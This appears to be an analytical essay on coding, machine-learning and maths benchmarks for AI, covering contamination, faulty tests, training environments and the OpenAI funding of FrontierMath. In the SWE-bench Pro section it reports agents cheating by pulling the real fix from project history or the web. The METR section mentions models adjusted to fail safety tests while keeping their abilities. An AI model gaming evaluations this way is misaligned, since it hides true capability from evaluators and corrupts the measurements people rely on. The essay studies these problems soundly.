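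How much of the leak came from the benchmark is also hard to tell. A task's ID consists of the project's name and the pull request number, so Gemini could have learned the answer from Django's own GitHub page. GPT-5.2 was recalling Django's release notes. A developer can remove copies of the benchmark from its training text, but removing the answers would also mean removing much of Django. Even copies are hard to catch. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped any document in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences also appeared in a test, but it still found rephrased questions and solutions from a maths competition in the training data. Canary strings and password protection, which OpenAI recommends for new tests, can't keep code out of training data when that code was public years before the test existed.

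*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect of contamination by recalculating the scores of the ten best leaderboard entries without the tasks it identifies as contaminated. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8% of their value, which would take an agent from 80% to about 71%. The drop was under 10% on tasks of less than an hour and over 20% on tasks of one to four hours. This suggests that memorization helps most with hard problems, but the benchmark has so few long tasks that a handful could account for the difference. An earlier study, described in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), found that models could name the right file paths for SWE-bench up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for files from elsewhere, which shows that models can often guess correctly.

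Scores kept rising after OpenAI stopped reporting them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic removed problems that the model seemed to have memorised, and the improvement remained whether it defined memorisation strictly or loosely. That is good evidence that the newer model was better, but the 93.9% score itself is hard to trust. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had judged nearly impossible. It may have been very good at guessing what each project's developers would do, or it may have remembered their solutions.

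### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. To make leaks less likely, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, bought private codebases from start-ups and took public code only from projects whose licences require anyone who builds on the code to share their work on the same terms. They hoped these licences would keep commercial developers from training on the code. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from the start-ups and 858 are held out to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The original fixes average 107 lines across four files.

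The same models did much worse on the start-ups' code. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. The gap could arise because the models had seen the public code in training, or because company code is messier. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of working in business codebases.

Later in 2026, OpenAI reported that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting point depends on the set-up, since Scale AI's own table has Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.6%. The set-up also made a large difference in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that had adopted the test to inform discussions of AI safety. With only a basic command line, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored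 38.3%, compared with OpenAI's 54.4%.

CAIS also caught agents cheating. Some searched the project's stored history for the real fix, and others looked for it online. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the test because some models had copied solutions from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

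In OpenAI's second audit, an automated check flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, and a team of AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed them separately. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken and the agents' review found 200, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so if the engineers were right, it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these had tests that were too lenient and let incomplete fixes through, but the engineers named this as the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The split is rough because some tasks had several faults, but the best model still seems to have passed a few dozen tasks whose tests should have rejected reasonable solutions. This resembles what happened with SWE-bench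 Verified, though the leaks were rarer on Pro, where OpenAI couldn't get any model to reproduce a complete fix.

Launch announcements have since switched to newer benchmarks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* opens with results on Frontier-Bench and GDPval-AA, which test coding and office work.

### The same recipe as training data

Jimenez and colleagues released the original benchmark with a training set of 19,000 pull requests from 37 other projects. The training set didn't include working copies of the software, so nobody could run the tests, and a model could only learn to imitate the human fixes. The larger of the two models they trained this way solved 0.70% of SWE-bench.

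In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used SWE-bench's scripts to extract training tasks from 11 new projects. They spent about 200 hours getting the software to run, which gave them 2,438 tasks with working tests. They then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks, and trained a smaller open model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, to imitate 491 successful attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Training a second model to pick the most promising of several attempts raised the score to 32.0%.

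The 200 hours were a bottleneck, as was the need for a written issue with a matching test. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead built tasks from any useful change in a project's history. It generated tests if the change had none, and used a language model to write the bug report from the change and the failing tests. A model trained on 400 attempts at tasks with these model-written reports scored 27.8%, nearly the same as the 28.0% scored by a model trained on 400 attempts at tasks with human-written ones.

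*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with SWE-bench, reversed the original procedure by getting a project running first and then breaking it. It used a language model to insert mistakes, altered the code mechanically or undid old fixes, and kept every change that made a passing test fail. Producing 50,137 tasks from 128 projects this way cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

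Wei and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning without running any code. They gathered about 11 million pull requests and trained on a selection with clear bug reports. The reward ranged from 0 to 1 based on how closely the text of the model's patch matched the human one, or was −1 if the patch was in the wrong format. Training worked even though this verifier is crude and gives a low reward to a correct fix written differently.

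| Training data | Source | Tasks | Model trained | SWE-bench Verified before | After, one attempt | After, choosing among many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Pan and colleagues | 2,438 | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 7.0% | 20.6% | 32.0% |
| R2E-Gym | Jain and colleagues | 8,135 (4,578 used) | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 7.0% | 34.4% | 51.0% |
| SWE-smith | Yang and colleagues | 50,137 | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 6.8% | 40.2% | not tested |
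| SWE-RL | Wei and colleagues | selected from 11 million pull requests | Llama 3.3 70B | not given | not given | 41.0% |

Some of the improvement down the table comes from a stronger teacher model rather than the tasks. SWE-smith's model learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was stronger than the other models' teachers. When trained on 500 successful attempts by older teachers, it scored 28.2%, about the same as R2E-Gym's model with a training set of that size.

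Later collections are larger still. *SWE-Dev* (2025) followed the SWE-bench method to get 38,000 training tasks from 4,413 projects, and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) automated the process to get 100,000 tasks from about 5,200 projects. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) published both a benchmark of 1,632 tasks in seven programming languages and 4,723 more tasks for reinforcement learning.

### How much of the gain was real

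Leaked answers can't easily explain the results in the table. All four teams left the 12 SWE-bench projects out of their training data, so their models had to apply what they learned to different projects. The original Qwen and Llama models may have been trained on answers from the internet, but they scored badly before the teams' extra training.

Much of what the models learned was how to take the test, though. Before training, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B got stuck repeating the same action on 29.4% of the tasks, and Llama 3.3 wrote its patch in the right format only 12.2% of the time. Given the relevant files, Llama fixed 5.4% of the problems before SWE-RL training and 34.8% after. A copy of Llama that Wei and colleagues trained by imitation learned the format just as well and fixed 29.6%, so reinforcement learning added about five percentage points beyond that.

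The model also improved on some tasks it hadn't been trained for. Its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but only from 70.9% to 73.7% when answers were marked without regard to format. Its accuracy at predicting a short program's output rose from 61.9% to 75.5%, but the imitation-trained copy reached 75.1%. Its general knowledge hardly changed. So training on bug fixes produced some broader skill, though less than the headline numbers suggest.

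These models were also behind the frontier. When SWE-smith's model set the record for open models at 40.2%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already at 62.3%. Three of the four teams had trained their models on attempts by Claude or GPT-4o. Free environments helped academics and smaller companies copy a skill that the leading developers' models already had. The environments may have helped the leading developers too, but those companies haven't published what they train on and can afford to build their own from GitHub.

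The best evidence that frontier models have really improved comes from outside the public tasks. Anthropic gives applicants for one engineering job a difficult two-hour exam, and Claude Opus 4.5 has outscored every human candidate so far, using a method that picks among several attempts. Knowing Django's release notes would not help on that exam. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 20.2% in 2025 on *Skywork-SWE*, a set of 10,169 newly collected tasks. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) takes this as a sign that SWE-bench scores are too high. Faulty tests may explain part of the gap, since OpenAI found them in its hand-checked set.

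If *BenchChecker* is about right, leaked answers added at most nine or ten points to Opus 4.5's score of 80.9%. Scores had started at 33.2% with GPT-4o, so most of the rise must have come from better models and better scaffolds. Competition for higher scores probably contributed to both. Wei and colleagues describe SWE-bench as a focal point for research and say researchers began working on real software issues after it appeared. But companies were also selling coding assistants, and paying customers are a stronger reason to improve at fixing bugs than a leaderboard.

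### What the safety revision added

OpenAI isn't responsible for most of this. Jimenez and colleagues were academics who wanted a harder test to guide the development of language models, and they described progress on it as a step towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". Safety wasn't one of their stated aims, although Open Philanthropy has since funded one co-author's research group. Jimenez and colleagues published their training set ten months before SWE-bench Verified came out, and by the time of that release the best agents had reached 20% on the full test and 43% on the easier SWE-bench Lite.

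The training environments also drew more on the original SWE-bench than on Verified. SWE-Gym used its scripts, and the later projects adapted its way of checking a fix with tests. None of them depended on OpenAI's main contribution, the task-by-task review. Their tasks probably have many of the faults that OpenAI's reviewers found in the original, but models improved anyway. Fair tests matter much more for measurement than for training, because training can still work with many wrong rewards as long as the right ones outnumber them.

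The SWE-smith team trained a model on all 1,699 of OpenAI's ratings to estimate task difficulty, and used the model to show that their artificial bugs were about as difficult as real ones. This helped them describe their data, but it played no part in training the agent that scored 40.2%.

OpenAI's revision mattered more as a way to measure progress. GPT-4o scored twice as high on the cleaned set, so a given improvement in a model would add roughly twice as many points. Larger differences make it easier to see which of two designs is better, and they look more impressive in a launch chart. The container software made the test easier to run, and a leading company's support made the scores more credible.

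If OpenAI hadn't cleaned up the test, someone else probably would have before long. The developers of Agentless, the scaffold behind GPT-4o's 33.2%, were finding similar problems at the same time, and OpenAI credited their work as concurrent in its announcement. A rival clean-up might have been smaller or slower to catch on, but a reasonable guess is that a reliable public score would have come a few months later. The models themselves would have been delayed less, because the leading companies could use private tests and customer feedback to judge whether their coding models were improving.

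In return, SWE-bench Verified gave OpenAI's safety staff a test of model autonomy that no longer missed half of what GPT-4o could do, and other companies and outside researchers could use it to check their own models. It worked for about 18 months, until contamination made it unreliable. The contamination came mostly from code that was already public in 2023, so keeping the 500 tasks private would not have prevented it. A private test would have needed new problems with unpublished answers, and writing those costs far more than selecting existing problems from GitHub.

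## Tests of whether AI can do AI research

In October 2024, two months after SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI released MLE-bench. It tests AI agents on a more sensitive skill, training machine-learning models. METR released RE-Bench, a smaller test of research engineering, the same year.

Evaluators care about this skill because AI companies could use it to build better AI. If agents did much of the research, new models could arrive faster than anyone could assess their capabilities, and each could help build the next. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) point out in *MLE-bench* that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all cover autonomy or AI research, and that companies could use the test to apply those policies.

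AI research is also the most awkward skill to publish a test for, because a developer who trains on the test gets a model that can help improve every other ability, including hacking.

Chan and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that agents able to rewrite the code that trains them might advance the best models much faster than people can. They published the test to support research on agents and to "increase transparency into acceleration risks at research labs". They discuss the danger of such agents there, but not the chance that a public test would help people build them.

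### How MLE-bench works

The tasks come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a set of data. In one contest, entrants predict which tissue images show cancer. Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 finished competitions, dropped those that Kaggle vets less strictly, went through the remaining 586 by hand, and chose 75. They thought an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of these, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15, not counting the time to train the model. They also set aside seven extra competitions so that people could develop agents without tuning them to the test.

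The agent gets the description and the data, and must submit a file of predictions. Kaggle often keeps the real answers secret, so the researchers usually held back 10% of the public training data as a new test set. The grader scores the predictions and looks up where that score would have placed on the human leaderboard. In a contest with more than 1,000 teams, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 10%, a silver the top 5% and a gold roughly the top 1%. The main result is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal.

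This gave OpenAI a demanding human baseline without having to hire anyone. Contestants often spend weeks or months on an entry, and only nine people have ever won medals in 75 competitions. However, the agents had newer methods than many of the contestants.

Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor per competition. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, winning medals in 16.9% of the competitions with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle contests. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% with AIDE, but only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview won medals in 34.1%.

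Winning solutions to Kaggle contests are public, so a model could have memorised them. To check, the researchers rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the contests hard to recognise. GPT-4o scored 8.4% on the rewritten versions and 8.5% on the originals, which suggests that memorisation did not raise its score much, but the test covered only this one model from 2024.

### Agents built for the leaderboard

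MLE-bench soon became a standard target. *AIRA_2*, a 2026 paper about the successor to Meta's AIRA-dojo agent, says that researchers typically evaluate agents for AI research on tests like it. The leaderboard on the code page for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* includes AIRA-dojo, several versions of Google's MLE-STAR, and agents from start-ups and universities. Some entries use the same model and the same time limit, which makes it possible to see how much the scaffold matters:

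| Model | Earlier agent | Medals | Later agent | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE, October 2024 | 17.1% | R&D-Agent, May 2025 | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ML-Master, June 2025 | 29.3% | InternAgent, September 2025 | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Famou-Agent, October 2025 | 43.6% | Famou-Agent 2.0, December 2025 | 59.6% |

The last pair shows a 16-point gain in under three months with the same model. That is nearly as much as the best agent's total score when the test came out.

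By February 2026, the top entry had scored 77.8%, but its developers had disclosed that it used leaked answers. OpenAI lists four competitions whose files give away the answers, or nearly so. One asks which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, and its data names the giver where known. The four competitions together are worth 5.3 points, so these leaks alone can't explain the lead over the best entries without known leakage, which scored 61.3%. OpenAI has put off fixing the faults in its safety test until a second version because repairs would invalidate the scores already on the leaderboard.

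The highest recent score without a leakage warning is 76.0%, from *Pro² Agent* (2026) in November. That agent had 48 hours per competition, twice the usual limit, and the result comes from a single run. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals in 72% of competitions, but it counts a competition if any of three runs won a medal, which gives a higher figure than averaging the runs.

Medals are also a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a contest to spot cactuses in aerial photos where 150 teams share a perfect score of 1, so an agent that scores 0.99996 gets no medal. In the paper's experiments, one agent won twice as many gold medals as another but placed lower on average.

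It is uncertain how far this progress carries over to AI research. Kaggle contests come with clean data and a clear target, while researchers often have to decide what the problem is and how to measure success. AIDE's large lead over general-purpose scaffolds in 2024 suggests that some of the skill is specific to contests. A scaffold that tries hundreds of variations and keeps the best would still be useful in a lab, where much of the work is tuning systems to improve a metric.

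### RE-Bench

The tasks in METR's RE-Bench are closer to what AI companies do. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) reports that there are seven, and that in each one the agent must either reduce a model's error or make code run faster. Evaluators compare the result with a reference solution. *How to game the METR plot* estimates that the tasks take a human eight hours or more.

RE-Bench is now part of a larger suite that METR uses to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For most of the suite, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that these professionals have about five years' relevant experience on average, and that they probably take longer than someone doing similar work in their own job because they start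 without any background on the task.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives success rates from METR's logs, with every run marked as a pass or a fail. Among models available in late 2024, o1-preview passed 1% of the time and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9%. GPT-5 later reached 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62%, and, in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 97%. GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added to its results on the same day as Opus 4.6, passed only 25% of the time. Such a wide gap between two leading models is a reason to be cautious about any one model's score on these seven tasks.

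The rest of the suite is also becoming too easy for the newest models. METR reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that these models couldn't do relatively few of its 228 tasks. Only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

### What METR publishes and what it keeps private

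METR publishes some tasks in full and keeps others private. The RE-Bench instructions and run logs are public. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes four levels of privacy for HCAST, the largest part of the suite. At the most private level, nobody outside METR has seen or used the task. In between, the problem is online but the solution isn't. At the least private level, both are online, so models may have memorised the answers.

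METR takes more care with new tasks. It instructs task authors not to post any details on the public web, to keep their files private, and to avoid AI assistants that might train on the conversation. When METR tests an open model, it uses only hosting companies that agree not to retain any data, because otherwise its private tasks could leak through the companies' records.

In its guidelines on drawing out a model's abilities, METR (2024) says that developers should not train models on solutions to the tasks in the suite, and recommends filtering training data to remove them. This covers only the suite's own tasks, so a developer could comply and still train on thousands of similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could raise its score by training on machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, since at the time only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most, and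 one or two extra successes made a visible difference.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes METR's speculation about why agents do unusually well on MirrorCode, another of its tests. One possible reason was that "AI companies are already training on similar tasks". METR can keep its questions secret, but that can't stop companies from training the skill being tested, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so.

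### Why finding a model's limits can mean training it

A safety test has to show what skilled people could get a model to do. METR gives three reasons in its guidelines. Someone might steal the model and train it further, or a lab employee might modify it. Millions of users might find clever prompts that the evaluators missed. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test while leaving most of its ability intact. METR therefore tells evaluators to give the model good tools and at least basic training in following instructions and acting as an agent, then keep improving it on practice tasks before the real test.

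If an agent keeps submitting its work without checking it, despite having plenty of time left, METR calls the failure "spurious" because a little training or a reminder in the scaffold would fix it. METR says evaluators should fix such failures even if they first appear during the real test. If the agent misunderstands a difficult technical concept, evaluators should try to train that weakness away on the practice tasks, but should not correct any failures that remain in the real test. METR classes a failure as spurious only if the fix would work on nearly any kind of task, so the fixes it insists on are the ones most likely to make an agent more useful in general.

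The evaluators then write a report explaining why the agent fell short on each test run. They must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically, and to do that honestly they have to look for one. A company that runs this process on its own model ends up with a better agent and a list of the agent's remaining weaknesses, and can use both in its next product.

Testing agents without first improving them would be worse for safety, because the test would underestimate the danger. Outside evaluators can limit how much their work speeds up capabilities by keeping their improved agents private, although this makes their results harder to check. The benefit to leading companies may be small anyway. METR said in 2024 that it expected these companies to have significantly better agents than the ones it supplied.

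### Are a few dozen tasks too few to train on?

People who publish these tests often reply that a small test is useful for measurement but nearly useless for training, which takes thousands of tasks. Training on machine-learning tasks is also slow, because an agent's code has to train a model before anyone knows how good the code is, whereas a bug fix can be checked in seconds. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run of the code on MLE-bench tasks took 196 seconds on average. At that speed, eight attempts of 20 steps each would take almost nine hours of computing for one round of training on one task.

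Researchers first responded by collecting more tasks. In *MLE-Dojo*, Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) wrote that existing tests gave developers no environment to train agents in. They took 68 competitions from MLE-bench and 74 from a similar test called DSBench, and prepared 75 more from Kaggle in a format modelled on MLE-bench's. After removing duplicates, they had more than 200 competitions and set aside 150 for training.

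Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AceGRPO*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on machine-learning tasks. Such tasks are scarce, so they stretched their supply by saving the model's half-finished work. Every broken program or mediocre solution became a new exercise in which the model had to repair or improve it. To choose exercises, they multiplied the spread of rewards in the last group of attempts by the room left for improvement:

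P = σ × (1 − μ)

where σ and μ are the standard deviation and average of the rewards, with limits on extreme values. An exercise on which every attempt earns the same reward scores zero. The trained model's medal rate on the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions rose by 24.25%. If that means percentage points, as the figure suggests, it is about five more competitions.

Zhou and colleagues at Meta tested the reply more directly by starting from MLE-bench. They used 60 competitions: the seven set aside for development and all the others except the easiest 22. AI agents reduced each competition to its basic structure, moved it to a new setting and generated a tiny dataset with a hidden rule to discover. A contest about animal photos might become one about road damage. This produced 848 training tasks with 50 to 200 examples each and cut the average running time to 14 seconds.

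OpenAI's medals became part of the reward. A model earned up to 0.1 for setting out its reasoning properly and 0.3 for submitting a valid file, then a further 0.1 for beating the median, 0.2 for reaching bronze, 0.2 for silver and 0.1 for gold. These rewards were cumulative, so an attempt good enough for silver could earn 0.9.

On the 22 competitions held out for testing, the three models that Zhou and colleagues trained went from three medals to five, from four to five, and from three to six. Gains that small could be partly luck, and the largest model won no extra medals when it used AIDE. But it did improve on 62 other Kaggle tasks. With one scaffold, its share of valid entries there rose from 71% to 84%, and its score for ranking against people rose from 29 to 39. Some of the gain was real, and a good part of it came from submitting valid entries more often.

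They also tried training models to imitate Claude's attempts at the 60 original tasks. The two smaller models won no more medals than before, and the largest became so dependent on the scaffold used in training that its rate of valid entries on the other tasks fell from 71% to 18%. These results support the reply when it comes to copying solutions, but the reply fails once a developer can use the tasks as patterns for making new ones, which AI models now do cheaply.

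Reinforcement learning may not need many tasks. In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on nine machine-learning tasks and report that it performed about as well as agents using much larger models such as GPT-5. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) reports that an even smaller model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight of 12 MLE-bench tasks after training. That comparison treats training as another way to solve a given task, so it is weaker evidence that the model would do well on new tasks.

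None of this shows that MLE-bench greatly sped up the development of AI that is better at AI research. The trained models were small, and in Zhou and colleagues' main set-up, all of them won fewer medals than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without this training. Kaggle's archive was already public and DSBench appeared at about the same time as MLE-bench, so someone would probably have built a similar training environment within months even without MLE-bench. OpenAI's main contributions were carefully prepared tasks, a convenient way to grade them and a leaderboard. The leaderboard seems to have had the most effect, through the scaffolds people built to climb it.

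The reply is stronger for RE-Bench. Its seven tasks give an AI company little to work from, even for generating variations. A company that wants to teach a model to speed up training code has plenty of its own code for the model to practise on, and can buy more material from vendors.

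## FrontierMath and its funding by OpenAI

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions, but many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this. Epoch AI had seemed to be keeping the problems private, as METR does with its most sensitive tasks.

Epoch AI studies where AI is heading and publishes its findings. It isn't a safety organisation in the way METR is, but Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given it about $13 million by late 2024, according to its published list of funders. Some of the people who later complained had also thought of FrontierMath as a way to watch for dangerous abilities.

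### How the test works

The best models already scored over 90% on MATH in 2024, so that test could no longer show much improvement. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a replacement that more than 60 mathematicians helped create. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one of its problems. The problems had to be new and unpublished, so that no model could have read the answers.

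Each answer also had to be something a program can check, such as a whole number or a matrix. One sample problem asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. The model can reason at length and run code, then submits a short program that outputs its answer. It gets one point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. The answers are so large or complicated that a model should have less than a 1% chance of guessing them. But only the answer is graded, so a model that spots a pattern in some calculations can score as well as one that proves why the pattern holds.

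Other mathematicians checked each problem for mistakes and rated its difficulty. Reviewers rechecked a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20, but the actual error rate later turned out to be much higher. Epoch tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

### The funding dispute

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached a deal with OpenAI, which ordered 300 problems. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved.

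Epoch asked for that permission before the November announcement but received it only in time for 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and said that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. About seven hours before OpenAI's livestream, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking the company for its support, but didn't say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see them.

In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained about this on LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch had made contributors sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email about the problems or type them into online editors. The contractor believed that most people took this to mean that only Epoch would have the questions. The contractor argued that, before agreeing to the work, contributors should have had the chance to consider whether it might make AI more capable. A later comment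 added that many people accept lower pay from a non-profit than they would from OpenAI.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director and now a co-leader of the training-environment start-up Mechanize, apologised in the replies and wrote that Epoch should have refused any deal that kept contributors uninformed. Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI could see a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but said there was "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training".

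Some readers urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor doubted this would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept the promise and people often train on data without noticing. Another commenter thought a written promise would still be worth having, since OpenAI would face a bigger legal risk if a whistleblower revealed that it had broken the promise.

The AI critic Gary Marcus wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained on the problems indirectly, for example by generating variations of them. He called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). OpenAI's Nat McAleese then denied both direct and indirect training, and said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". According to McAleese, OpenAI downloaded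 the problems long after it had frozen the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. This is believable because work on the problems had started only around September 2024, which left little time for them to influence a model announced in December, but McAleese's statement covers only o1 and o3.

Epoch's account of its held-out set also changed. Besiroglu's apology gave the impression that Epoch already had a set of problems OpenAI had never seen. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing the set. Epoch then said that the set would contain 50 problems and that OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions.

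In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that the set was worthless because OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve the 50 problems. That would be cheap for OpenAI, so the set could catch careless training on the solutions but not deliberate cheating.

Epoch admitted that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was funding the project. It had told some of them, without naming OpenAI, but not others. Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they started, and to announce sponsors publicly.

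Rute (2025), writing in an online chat for users of Lean, called the affair a huge mistake but thought people were being too hard on Epoch, because until recently most benchmarks had been public and any company could have trained on them. That is a fair point about contamination, but OpenAI had access to FrontierMath that other companies didn't, while a public benchmark is equally available to all of them.

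### Two scores for o3

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent test of o3. Epoch published one on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. In that test, o3 scored about 10%, less than half the score OpenAI had announced.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or given o3 more computing power to think with. It had also tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

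The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on those. Extra computing power is a more likely explanation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the o3 that OpenAI released in April seems to have used less computing power than the one it had demonstrated.

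So both scores may be accurate, and the gap doesn't imply that OpenAI trained on the answers. But OpenAI's score came from a system that customers couldn't buy. Such gaps are unusual. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, most of Epoch AI's results closely matched the scores developers had published.

### From 5% to 97.6%

OpenAI also commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers spent weeks on short research projects and condensed each one into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch thought AI might take decades to solve some of the problems. When it launched the set in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%.

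| System | Developer | Could the developer see any problems? | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | yes, 28 of 48 | original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | yes, 28 of 48 | original | 38% |
| AI co-mathematician | Google | no | original | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | yes, some | revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | no | revised | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | yes, some | revised | 97.6% |

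The last three scores come from a Chinese news report by henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. The 97.6% is OpenAI's own figure and means that Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, so Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated 14 months after launching it.

Scores on the original and revised tests aren't comparable. OpenAI found more mistakes than expected while testing its models, and Epoch responded with a full audit in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians checked them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, about eight times the rate the first reviewers had found. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and dropped seven. If the faults in those 19 problems all made the expected answer impossible to reach, a perfect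 model would have scored only about 62% on the original 50 problems. Part of the jump from 48% to 83% therefore came from fixing the test.

Most of the progress since 2025 still looks real, though there were good reasons to doubt it at first. Early in 2025, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that o3-mini did well on FrontierMath but, as far as the author knew, couldn't solve any recent International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Unlike the Olympiad, FrontierMath doesn't require proofs and gives credit for a correct answer however the model finds it. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem apparently by finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

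Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem that Astra solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems, which no model could do by memorizing a benchmark.

### Whether seeing the problems raised the scores

Epoch protected Tier 4 better than the first 300 problems. It withheld from OpenAI the questions and solutions to 20 of the 48 private problems. This addresses Romer's objection, because if OpenAI's models had learned the answers to the other 28, they should do much worse on the 20.

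OpenAI's models have not consistently scored higher on the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI could see. GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and five of them were among the 20 hidden from OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the hidden Tier 4 problems and 25% of those OpenAI could see. On the easier tiers, it solved 42% of the hidden problems and 52% of the rest. Neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant.

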